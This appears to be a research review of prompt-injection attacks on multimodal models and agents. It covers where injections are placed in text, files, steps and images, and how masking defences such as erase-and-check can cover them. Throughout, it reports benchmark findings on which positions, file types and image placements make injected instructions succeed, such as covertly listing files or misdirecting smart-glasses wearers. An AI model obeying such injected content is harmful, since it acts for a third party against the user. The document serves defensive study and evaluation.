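# Which prompt-injection positions masking and sanitisation defences cover in multimodal models

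## How injected content reaches a multimodal model, and what it means to cover a position

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places content in a language model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it should work on through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data.

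A vision-language model (VLM) turns an image into vectors and processes them alongside the text, so an attacker can put an injection in the image. Sanitisation defences delete, blur or rewrite parts of the input before the model acts on it. They aim to remove injected content and keep the rest usable. Masking, the simplest form of sanitisation, overwrites or deletes chosen words, pixels or image vectors. How much these defences protect the model depends on where the injection is, how large it is and how many pieces the attacker has split it into.

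NIST separates two kinds of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party controls something the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind. The paper's list of delivery routes includes web pages fetched by a search tool, emails sent to an assistant, and prompts hidden in images.

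A user might ask an email assistant to summarise a message with a screenshot of a delivery schedule attached. The sender controls every pixel of the screenshot and could put an instruction in it. If the assistant follows that instruction, the user may get a false summary. An assistant that can also send mail could do more harm. NIST gives the example of a model in an email client that forwards certain messages to the attacker's inbox.

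### From pixels to image tokens

An encoder first cuts the screenshot into small square patches and computes a vector for each. Most current models then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation, and a connector converts the result into the format the language model uses for words. The vectors that come out are image tokens. For an image of H × W pixels, patches P pixels wide and merging in D × D blocks, *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives their number as

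$$N = \frac{HW}{D^2P^2}$$

Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, has P = 16 and D = 2. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates that this gives 784 tokens for an 896 × 896 image. The tokens form a 28 × 28 grid, and each represents 32 × 32 pixels. Google's Gemma 3 is coarser. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 computes 4,096 patch vectors for an image of the same size and averages them into 256 tokens, so each token represents 56 × 56 pixels.

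Suppose the sender has added a strip of text 320 pixels wide and 64 high. On Qwen3-VL's grid, the strip touches 20 tokens if it lines up with the squares and up to 33 if it does not. On Gemma 3's grid, it touches between 12 and 21. The same injection can therefore touch a different number of tokens in each model, which matters when a defence masks tokens instead of pixels.

The model then joins the image tokens and the text tokens into one sequence, in LLaVA's case with the image first. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) writes the full input of LLaVA, a widely studied open VLM, as $X = [E_A; E_T]$, where $E_A$ is the image vectors and $E_T$ is the text vectors. Joining them this way gives the user's typed words no priority over words that the encoder picked up from the image, so any such priority has to come from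 training.

An image token mainly represents its own square of the image, but every patch can draw on every other inside the encoder, so some information about an injected strip ends up in neighbouring tokens. Neo and colleagues measured this spread with ordinary objects in photographs by replacing the tokens over an object with an average vector and asking LLaVA to describe the image. The model failed to mention a third of the objects it had previously named, and 72% when the adjacent ring of tokens was also replaced. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, found the same pattern in the newer InternVL-3.5, where recognition fell from 83.3% to 33.2% without the object's own tokens and to 20.7% without two further rings. Some of the extra loss may come from removing the object's surroundings, and neither experiment tested injected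 instructions. Still, it is safer to mask before the encoder, because overwriting a pixel there removes its information before it can spread.

Some models also receive the same image content by two routes. InternVL-3.5 splits a large image into tiles and adds a shrunken copy of the whole, so the injected strip would appear in both. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed an object from only one of the two views, recognition dropped by less than 10 percentage points, compared with 50 when they removed it from both. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder inside the first three layers of the language model, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A defence that blanks only the tokens at the language model's input would leave those additions in place.

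### Three forms of image injection

Rendered text, meaning readable words drawn into the picture, is the simplest form. A VLM that can read the schedule will also read the line the sender added to it. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) embeds such text in natural photographs, while Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, draw it as pop-ups over screenshots of real websites. A person may not notice the words. The earlier attacks that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues survey include faint text in screenshots and instructions that become visible only after software shrinks the image. A filter that inspects the full-size file can miss instructions of the second kind, because the encoder may receive a resized copy.

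An adversarial patch is a bounded region whose pixels the attacker has optimised to steer the model, and it need not contain any words. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a rectangle of m × n pixels pasted over the image with its corner at a chosen pixel [i, j]. The attacker can set the pixels inside the rectangle to any values but leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

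A whole-image perturbation reverses that bargain: the attacker may touch every pixel, but only slightly. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, state the limit as

$$\|y_{adv} - y\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where y is the original image and $y_{adv}$ the altered one. In the commonest version (p = ∞) no pixel value may move by more than ε. The result looks almost the same to a person. *DE-FIVE* (2026) illustrates the danger with a malicious résumé, whose image leads the model to carry out a hidden prompt that the user never supplied.

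*Localize and Neutralize* groups patches with whole-image perturbations, because attackers make both by optimisation, and puts visible text and layouts in a separate class. That division makes sense for studying how attacks arise. For masking, however, patches belong with rendered text, because both occupy a bounded region that a mask could hide, while a whole-image perturbation does not.

A filter that scans text catches none of the three, because the only text in the assistant's input is the user's own request. The injection is present as pixel values and later as vectors, which neither a keyword search nor a text classifier takes as input. Optical character recognition (OCR) can convert rendered words into text the filter can scan when the letters are clear enough, but it can't recover anything from a patch that contains no words.

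### What it means to cover a position

The most useful definition comes from image classification. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, asked how to mask a patch when nobody knows where it is, and their answer carries over to text and to image tokens. Call each unit that a defence can delete a site: a pixel, a word or an image token. The attacker alters a set of sites Ω and may write anything there. R is the family of sets from which the attacker may choose, and M is the defence's list of masks, each of them a set of sites to delete. The masks cover R if

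$$\forall\, \Omega \in R \;\; \exists\, m \in M : \;\; \Omega \subseteq m$$

In words, every region the attacker could use lies entirely inside at least one mask. A mask that hides only nine tenths of the injected strip does not cover it. The defender does not need to know which mask covers the region, only that one in the list does.

If a screenshot is divided into ten horizontal bands and three masks hide bands 1–5, 4–8 and 6–10, any injection confined to three adjacent bands fits inside one of the masks. A four-band injection may not, since no single mask covers bands 3–6. Two separate injections in bands 1 and 10 also don't fit inside any single mask, although together they take up less space than a three-band injection. A whole-image perturbation occupies all ten bands, so only a mask over the entire picture covers it, and that mask also hides the schedule the model is meant to summarise.

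A claim of coverage therefore means little until someone fixes R. Four things fix it.

One constraint is where the attacker can write. An attacker who sends a screenshot can write anywhere in it, but one who rents an advertisement slot on someone else's page can write only in that slot.

Whether a mask can cover an injected region depends on its shape as well as its area. The 320 × 64 strip has about the same area as a square 143 pixels wide, but a square mask of that size cannot contain it. In their main setting, Xiang and colleagues assume one square patch, anywhere in the image, and a defender with a conservative estimate of its size. The guarantee no longer holds if that estimate is too low.

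Bands 1 and 10 illustrate why the number of separate pieces matters. Xiang and colleagues treat two patches, and sets of differently shaped patches, as extensions that need their own analysis.

The input channel is the easiest of the four to forget. An email has a subject line and a body as well as an attachment, and some web agents receive a list of the page's elements along with its screenshot. A mask list made of pixel regions includes no text, so its masks can't fully cover an injection that puts even one word in the message body. Attackers have reason to combine channels. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports cases in which a textual injection failed alone but succeeded when a visual one was added.

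### Removal, trust and utility

Coverage determines whether a mask removes the injected content, but not which output to use. With three masks, the assistant can produce three summaries, at least one of them from a clean picture, but it still has to work out which. Xiang and colleagues regard this as the hard part, because an attacker who knows the defence can manipulate the outputs from the masks that missed. A program can compare the labels an image classifier returns, but two correct summaries of the same schedule will differ in wording, so comparing them requires a judge. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether an output matched the attacker's target text, which a deployed assistant would not have.

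The mask that hides the sender's line may also hide information the user's task needs, such as Thursday's delivery. Utility, meaning how well the defended model still does what the user asked, depends more on which content a defence removes than on how much. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues blanked a random 8% of InternVL-3.5's image tokens, recognition fell from 83.3% to 83.1%. When they blanked roughly a tenth of the tokens, chosen because they lay over the object in question, it fell to the 33.2% reported above. A page of text is probably less redundant than a photograph, because each line states a different fact.

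Researchers mostly report attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The criteria for success vary between papers, so defences with the same reported ASR may perform quite differently. Some studies of web agents count the first click on injected content, others count only a completed harmful action, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues score the stages separately. *Localize and Neutralize* requires an exact string for one family of attacks and uses a language model's judgement for another.

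The ASR also depends on how much the attacker knows. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, with grey-box access in between. Separately, an attacker who knows the defence and designs the injection around it is called adaptive. The web-agent benchmark gives its adaptive attacker the defence's mechanism, inputs and decision rules but not its weights, and allows up to ten rounds of queries. These attacks completed the harmful action about 92% of the time on average, across 10 defence set-ups for agents that work from screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive page elements. Those defences were detectors, action checks and warnings in the prompt, so the figure does not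 measure masking, but it is a good reason to discount any low ASR measured only against fixed attacks.

A certificate avoids that problem by proving that no attack within stated limits can change the defended outcome, whatever the attacker knows. The proof covers every Ω in R and everything that could be written there. For a masking defence, the proof requires coverage, but the model must also keep giving the right answer under the masks. Whether it does varies from image to image. Xiang and colleagues check this on labelled test images and report the share that passes as certified robust accuracy. This figure estimates how the defence will perform in use, but it doesn't guarantee the result for a particular new image. An assistant's summary has no single correct label, so anyone certifying it must first specify which outcome has to stay fixed, for instance that the assistant forwards no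 mail.

Defences take four approaches to deciding which part of the input to remove or alter. Some try every candidate region in turn, so one can check whether the covering condition holds. Some mask regions at random, repeatedly, and take a vote over the results. Others first locate the injection and remove only that, so they cover only the injections the locator finds. The rest blur, compress or redraw the whole input, so they don't need to choose a region.

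## Where injections are placed and how placement changes their success

The covering condition requires only that a mask contain the injected region, wherever that region is, but measured attack success varies a lot with position. The same instruction can work in one file, corner or screenshot and fail in another. These differences matter most for defences without a certificate, because the main evidence for them is an attack success rate, which depends on where the testers put the attack.

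### Position within a text

Much of the work on text concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a function that reads an inbox or fetches a web page. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. They measured each injection's relative position in the tool's result as M/N, where M is the token on which the injection ended and N is the result's length in tokens, so 1 means the very end. Injections near the end worked best, with an average attack success rate of up to 70% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 47.7% across all positions.

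Some of the apparent effect of position may come from other differences between the injections, because this was not a controlled test. AgentDojo has fixed slots for injections, so one near the end of a tool result might be in a web page while one near the start is in a bank transaction. The share of the tool output that the attacker controlled also varied. It was large in the Slack setting, where attacks succeeded 92% of the time.

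Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Where You Inject Matters*. They kept the wording of the injection fixed and moved it between 36 surfaces, meaning places an agent reads from, such as a README file, a Slack message or a calendar entry. They tested the start, middle and end of each surface. The agents worked through 30 long tasks, and scripts checked whether they had carried out the attacker's goal. Guo and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent had read the injected text, so an injection it never saw was not counted as one it resisted.

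| Setting and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| General tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Injections at the end have the highest ASR in all three rows, but in coding they lead those at the start by only 0.4 percentage points, too little to count as a finding. The gap is clearest in general tool use. Guo and colleagues built that setting from AgentDojo's tasks and ran it on the same model, so it confirms the 2024 result under better control but is weak evidence about newer models. They suggest that recency explains the effect, because text at the end is closer to the point where the model picks its next action.

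The type of file containing the injection made a bigger difference. One injection told the agent to covertly list all the files on the system. GPT-5.4 obeyed it 86% of the time when it was in a README file, 61% in a TODO file, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. Averaged over seven attacker goals, the model obeyed injections in the two documentation files 2.6 times as often as injections in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, and say the term describes the model's behaviour, not anything they measured inside it.

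The file-listing attack succeeded least often from code files, but that ranking doesn't hold for every goal. Another injection asked for a scholarship-selection function that favoured applicants from certain groups. It never worked from the README but succeeded 10% of the time from code files, perhaps because a request for code looks less out of place there.

The ranking also changes with the model. GPT-4o was most vulnerable through web pages, local files and reviews, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through shared documents and calendar entries. In the coding tasks, Gemini opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs, but the injections it read there often succeeded. If Guo and colleagues had counted every attempt, those files would have looked almost harmless for Gemini, and a small change in which files it opened would have exposed the weakness.

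### Position in the sequence of steps

An agent reads its input over many steps, so an injection also has a position in time. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 87 tasks in 28 simulated software environments, with an average of more than 15 steps per task. They kept the style of attack fixed and put the injection at the earliest point the agent would read, the second earliest, or a random one. Earlier injections succeeded more often. When they varied which field of a single tool response held the injection, later fields had a higher attack success rate.

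The result for fields fits the AgentDojo finding. The result for timing is less certain, because moving an injection from the first available point to another also changes which tool and field contain it.

Guo and colleagues separated the two. They wrote versions of one office task for all 24 possible reading orders of its four surfaces, which gave 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4. The ASR was 6.8% when the agent read the injected surface first, 3.5% when it read it second, 5.4% third and 4.9% fourth, with overlapping confidence intervals, so reading order had little visible effect. But when attacks succeed this rarely, a test of this size could easily miss a difference of two or three points, and it covered only one task and one model. Mou and colleagues also used different wording and a different set of models, so timing may matter for some combinations of wording and model and not for others.

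For agents that work from screenshots, whether early or late injections succeed more often appears to depend on the model. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents, which look at the screen and operate the mouse, keyboard and files. Early injections appeared in the agent's first screenshot, for instance as the first email in the inbox, while late ones appeared only in a later screenshot, for instance as the last email. In the same agent framework, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late injections and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to early ones.

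The samples are small, so chance could explain some of the reversal. The benchmark's percentages imply about 13 Messenger cases and 26 email cases for these two agents, repeated over three runs. Both models are also old. However, attack rates stayed high for both early and late screenshots.

A masking defence has more positions to cover when the model sees a series of screenshots over time. In the earlier example of a screenshot divided into ten bands, an injection one band high had ten possible positions. Over 15 screenshots, it has 150, and a defence that sanitises only the first screenshot covers ten of them.

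### Position and size in an image

An attacker can target smart glasses by putting a printed instruction on a wall and waiting for a wearer to look at it. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses. Some attacks were meant to make the model give the opposite direction for an exit or describe a staircase as flat ground. Li and colleagues showed the photographs to 12 VLMs and used another language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded.

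One study tested four placements in the scene and concluded that the two top positions generally gave a higher attack success rate (ASR). The results for half of the models show that this pattern is uneven.

| Model | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
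| GPT-4o | 28.6% | 42.9% | 21.4% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.7% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.7% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

Almost every value is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests about 14 photographs per cell. The 51.7% for Qwen3-VL-235B is an exception and may be a misprint. With so few photographs, the value in any single cell is imprecise. For example, six successes out of 14 give an ASR of 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 21% to 67%.

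Pooling the positions into top and bottom gives weak evidence that top placements are stronger on average. Averaged over all 12 models, the ASR is about 28% for the top placements and 23% for the bottom ones. The top average is higher for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose strongest position is bottom left. However, the largest gap for any one model amounts to about three photographs out of 28, and the gap for Qwen3-VL-235B is close to zero. If all the models saw the same photographs, a few scenes in which the upper text happened to be easier to read would also raise the top average for most of them.

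It is better evidence that no single corner is strongest for every model, though these samples are also small. Top left gave the highest ASR for five models, top right for six and bottom left for one. Llama 4 Scout followed five times as many injections at top left as at top right, while GPT-4o followed more at top right.

Injections in text work better when placed late, but that advantage doesn't obviously carry over to images. Models usually process image tokens row by row from the top, so a simple recency effect would favour the bottom of the picture. The smart-glasses results lean slightly the other way. However, Li and colleagues moved the text around a real scene, which also changed its surroundings, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of token order.

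Distance had a larger effect than placement. Averaged over the 12 models, the attack success rate fell from about 27% at 1 metre to 13% at 2.5 metres.

| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.2% | 31.0% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 28.6% |

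The distance results are more reliable than the placement results, because each value is consistent with a sample of about 42 photographs. Success declines with distance at different rates across models. GPT-4o stopped following the injections at 2.5 metres, while the success rate against Gemini 3 Flash fell little after the first half metre.

Distance affects an injection's success largely by changing how big the sign appears. At 2.5 metres, a printed sign appears 40% as wide and 40% as high as it does at 1 metre, so it fills 16% as much of the image. It also loses sharpness, which makes the letters even harder to read. This is a problem for a defence that masks regions of fixed size, because the injections that worked best were also the largest in the frame and need the largest masks. A low ASR at 2.5 metres does not mean that someone standing that far from a sign is safe, because the attacker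 can print bigger letters.

Viewing angle mattered less. Moving from a frontal view to one at 45 degrees lowered the average attack success rate from about 22% to 19%, though it rose for Llama 3.2 11B. An oblique view turns a rectangular sign into a slanted shape, which may extend beyond a mask cut to fit the frontal view. Dim light lowered the average success rate by about three percentage points.

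When a camera is worn on the head, a sign's position in the image depends on how the wearer's head is positioned as well as on where the attacker put the sign. A sign at the upper left of a doorway may not appear in the upper left of the photograph, so R has to include every position in the frame.

### Why a weak position is not a safe one

All these studies report averages, and an attacker has no reason to accept the average position. If ASR(Ω) is the success rate of an attack in region Ω, a benchmark that spreads its attacks evenly over the allowed regions measures the first of these quantities, while an attacker who knows the best region gets the second:

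$$\text{ASR}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\Omega \in R} \text{ASR}(\Omega), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{worst}} = \max_{\Omega \in R} \text{ASR}(\Omega)$$

In the smart-glasses study, injections against Llama 4 Scout had a mean success rate of 18% across the four placements and 36% at the most successful placement. The 36% figure is probably too high, because the largest of four small-sample results tends to be one raised by chance.

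Guo and colleagues avoided that problem by ranking surfaces on one set of tasks and testing the ranking on another. Against GPT-4o, moving the same injection from a random surface to the best-ranked available one raised the ASR from 38.8% to 77.1%. When they held out attacker goals instead of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 25.6% to 34.7%. The injection was always at the end of the surface, so neither gain came from its position within the text.

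Attackers can choose placements using past success rates, without a good theory of which position is best. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the most promising placement for each task, and it did no better overall than a fixed ranking based on past success rates. With one attempt in the general tool-use setting, attacks succeeded 53% of the time using the fixed ranking and 42% using GPT-5.4's choices. An attacker who can try several placements can work down the ranking until one succeeds. Defenders who plan to have a model predict which parts of the input most need protection may get similarly poor predictions.

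Mou and colleagues conclude from their timing results that developers should strengthen safeguards in the first steps of a task. That is reasonable if a developer can check only some of the input, and it may stop attackers who can't choose their position, but those who can will move to a less protected one. Suppose a filter removed every injection from README and TODO files. In the coding tests, an attacker seeking the file listing could still put the same instruction in a data file, where it worked on GPT-5.4 30% of the time. The filter would cut the worst-case success rate from 86% to 30%, whereas a test on documentation files alone would show a drop to zero.

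A low ASR in one place may also be due more to the injection's wording than to its placement. Guo and colleagues found that, of the injections that failed in the general tool-use setting, GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected a third and ignored the rest. GPT-4o ignored 81% and rejected fewer than 1%. A model that ignores an injection without recognising it as an attack may well follow a better-written one. Guo and colleagues also trained a second model to write and place injections, then tested it on GPT-5.4 in 30 new cases. Its injections succeeded a third of the time, while three standard wordings placed in the same positions never succeeded.

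That result is a reason to be cautious about the near-zero figures for the newest models. With the fixed wording, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all had an ASR below 3% in every setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 67% in coding. The newer models may be much more robust, but GPT-5.4 also had an ASR of only 0.3% in the general tool-use setting with that wording, and the trained attacker still succeeded against it.

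The user's task can also change how effective an injection is at a given position. On Cao and colleagues' email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which controlled the browser, attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an injected instruction to send something is similar to what the user requested. Testing an assistant only on summaries may therefore underestimate the risk when it replies to emails.

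Many benchmarks fix the place of the attack in advance. Mou and colleagues list AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and AgentLAB, all security benchmarks for agents, as using predefined attack points. Their own benchmark searches for usable points but gives priority to those the agent reads early, so its results are less informative about late ones. In VPI-Bench the type of position depends on the website, with pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news pages and messages on the other two platforms. Li and colleagues chose the wording of their attacks by testing it below a clean image, and only then moved it around a room. The test images for ARGUS, a defence for multimodal models, have injected text only in a strip at the top or bottom.

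Testing injections in only one or two fixed positions makes it easy to overrate a sanitisation defence. For example, a defence that cropped the top and bottom edges of every image would remove every injection from a test set that placed text only in those strips. Its ASR would be close to zero, yet it would do nothing about a line of text across the middle. A detector trained on images with text in one position could learn a similar shortcut without its developers noticing. Averaging over positions can hide the same failure. If the undefended model follows 40% of injections in each of ten bands, and a defence stops every attack in nine bands and none in the tenth, the reported ASR is 4%, even though an attacker who finds the tenth band still succeeds 40% of the time.

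Testing more positions reduces this risk, but the number of tests grows quickly. Four corners, four distances and two angles make 32 combinations for one instruction and one model, even without the centre, which Li and colleagues did not test. Splitting the instruction into pieces multiplies that number again. Guo and colleagues put each injection on a single surface, so their results don't cover an attacker who spreads one injection over several files or repeats it in all of them.

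A useful report would at least give the attack success rate and number of trials for each position, and state both the highest and the mean rate.

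## Erasing every candidate stretch of a text prompt

A defence that checks every place where an attacker could have written does not need to predict the likely ones. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built such a defence for text, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It was designed for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce content it should refuse, and the proof behind its certificate depends on that setting.

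In these jailbreaks, the user adds tokens to a harmful request to stop the model from treating it as harmful. The tokens are often gibberish chosen by an algorithm. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack in which 20 added tokens cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on harmful prompts to 16%.

### The procedure and its proof

The defender picks a maximum erase length d and a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or safe. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the procedure has three steps:

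1. Pass the whole prompt to the filter.
2. Delete the last token and pass on what remains, then delete the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt as soon as the filter judges any version harmful. If it judges none harmful, label the prompt safe.

Suppose someone adds six tokens to a 15-token request for help with fraud, and d is 10. The filter may check the full 21-token text and ten shortened versions. The sixth shortened version is the original request, so if the filter labels it harmful, the procedure flags the prompt. The last four versions are also missing tokens from the request, but misclassifying them doesn't change the result because one positive is enough.

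Kumar and colleagues call this the suffix mode. In their insertion mode, the attacker can put one block anywhere, and the procedure deletes every run of up to d adjacent tokens, one run at a time. In the infusion mode, the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, and the procedure deletes every set of up to d tokens, one set at a time. Another version covers k separate blocks by deleting each combination of k runs, with each run up to d tokens long.

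The same proof works for all of them. Let F(P) be 1 if the filter judges P harmful and 0 otherwise. Let M be the list of token sets that the procedure deletes, including the empty set, which leaves the prompt whole. For a received prompt Q, the procedure returns

$$\text{EC}(Q) = \max_{m \in M} F(Q \setminus m)$$

Suppose the attacker made Q by inserting tokens at the positions Ω in a harmful request P. If Ω is in M, one of the versions is Q without Ω, which is P. A maximum can't be smaller than any of its terms, so

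$$\text{EC}(Q) \ge F(P)$$

For a set of harmful requests, the detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the same requests without an attack, whatever tokens the attacker adds. If the filter sometimes gives different verdicts on the same input, the same inequality holds for the probabilities of detection.

The proof needs a mask that removes the whole injected block but none of the request, which is stricter than the covering condition, Ω ⊆ m. In a 100-token prompt, 81 masks of 20 tokens each, one for every starting position, would cover any block of up to 20 tokens. But a mask that covers a six-token block would also delete 14 tokens of the request, and the filter might not recognise the rest as harmful. Erase-and-check tries every length as well as every position, so one version contains the request intact. Kumar and colleagues could therefore measure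 the guarantee on ordinary harmful prompts, without generating any attacks.

### What each mode covers and costs

For a received prompt of n tokens, including the attacker's, the suffix mode needs d + 1 checks. The other two main modes need

$$N_{\text{block}} = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d}(n-j+1), \qquad N_{\text{scattered}} = \sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

With n = 100 and d = 20, the block sum is 20 × 101 − 210 = 1,810. Checking the whole prompt as well brings the total to 1,811 checks.

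| Attack the mode allows | Checks for n = 100, d = 20 | Smallest attacks outside the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 21 | One token at the start; a 21-token suffix |
| One block anywhere | 1,811 | One token at each end; a 21-token block |
| Two blocks anywhere | About 1.28 million | Three well-separated tokens; a 41-token block |
| Scattered tokens | About 7 × 10²⁰ | Any 21 tokens |

The suffix mode does not cover a prefix, because deleting tokens from the end cannot remove the prefix and keep the request. The one-block mode covers a prefix, but not two tokens at opposite ends of the prompt. None of the three main modes covers a 21-token block, since none deletes more than 20 tokens. The two-block version covers it, because the two deleted runs can be adjacent. An attack outside the certificate may still fail, because the filter may recognise one of the versions, but this is not guaranteed.

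The attacker chooses the length of the block, so the defender has a reason to set d high. This is practical for one block, where doubling d to 40 raises the number of checks to 3,221. For scattered tokens it is impractical even at d = 20, because a filter making a million checks a second would need about 22 million years.

The checks mostly slow down ordinary users. The procedure stops at the first positive result, so it may catch an attack after a few checks, but it always runs the full list on a safe prompt.

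A longer list also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, and its errors were independent, a safe prompt would pass all 21 suffix checks 98% of the time but all 1,811 block checks only 16% of the time. Real errors are correlated because the versions of a prompt resemble one another, so the true pass rate could be much higher.

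### The results from 2023

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. The first was Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, which they prompted to classify each text. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller model, which they trained on harmful and safe prompts. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests.

The Llama 2 filter detected 92% of the AdvBench requests, and the DistilBERT filter detected all 120 held-out test requests. By the proof, these are also the certified detection rates in every mode and for every value of d. A perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%, and the DistilBERT filter was trained on other requests from the same collection. Attackers can also choose their own wording, and the certificate doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form.

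In suffix mode with d = 20, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster in the one-block mode, where Kumar and colleagues stopped at d = 12. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts at d = 30, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts that were labelled safe.

However, the prompts averaged only about 15 tokens, and none had more than 33, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms in longer texts. A 14-token prompt contains only 105 runs of adjacent tokens, no matter how large d is, which probably explains why the time per prompt rose only from 0.28 to 0.30 seconds between d = 10 and d = 30.

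Documents that an assistant reads are often much longer. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tests injection defences on contexts that average 4,032 words. If each word counts as one token, the one-block mode would need 80,451 checks at d = 20. The DistilBERT results imply roughly 3 milliseconds per check, so this would take about four minutes at that speed, but each check would be slower on a longer text.

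Checking for scattered tokens was slow even in short prompts. DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt to check every deletion of up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered tokens this way, and included the check to show that their method could be extended to such attacks.

The procedure flags a prompt if even one version looks harmful, because it is designed to prevent only one kind of error, labelling a harmful prompt safe. If it required a majority of versions to look harmful, it could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, since a longer suffix could leave attacker-written tokens in half the versions or more.

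### Faster versions without the certificate

Kumar and colleagues also proposed three shortcuts. Each skips some deletions, so the version that contains exactly the original request may never reach the filter.

RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. In suffix mode with d = 20, it checked 30% of them and detected more than 90% of attacked prompts, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt. A 30% sample has only a 30% chance of including the exact prompt from before the attack was added, so most detections must have come from other versions. In those cases, either the filter recognised a truncated request or the attack stopped working after losing some of its tokens.

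In each round, GreedyEC tries every single-token deletion and keeps the version that the filter scores as most harmful. After nine rounds, it detected over 94% of attacks with up to 20 added tokens, while flagging fewer than 4% of safe prompts. On a 100-token prompt, nine rounds take about 860 filter evaluations, fewer than half as many as the one-block mode needs. The defender also doesn't have to guess whether the attacker used a suffix or scattered tokens.

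GradEC treats the choice of deletions as an optimisation problem. It gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means deleted, and adjusts the weights using the filter's gradients:

$$\min_{w \in [0,1]^n} \text{Loss}\big(F(w \odot e),\ \text{harmful}\big)$$

Here e is the list of vectors that represent the tokens, w ⊙ e multiplies each vector by its weight, and F now returns a score instead of a yes or no. After each step, GradEC rounds the weights to 0 or 1 and passes the resulting text to the filter. After 100 steps, GradEC detected 76% of attacks that added 20 tokens. It needs access to the filter's gradients, which a commercial model may not provide.

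All three results come from attacks designed to fool the filter on the whole prompt. An adaptive attacker would instead look for added tokens that keep working after the defence has deleted some of them. RandEC and GreedyEC seem particularly vulnerable, because both did well against 20-token attacks even though they often left some of the attacker's tokens in place.

### Attacks that do more than add tokens

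The proof assumes that the attacker inserts tokens and leaves the request unchanged. If the attacker replaces one word of the request with a misleading one, deleting the replacement does not bring the original back. The filter may still recognise what remains, but its accuracy on intact requests no longer guarantees that it will. Kumar and colleagues' questions for future work include attacks that change the request.

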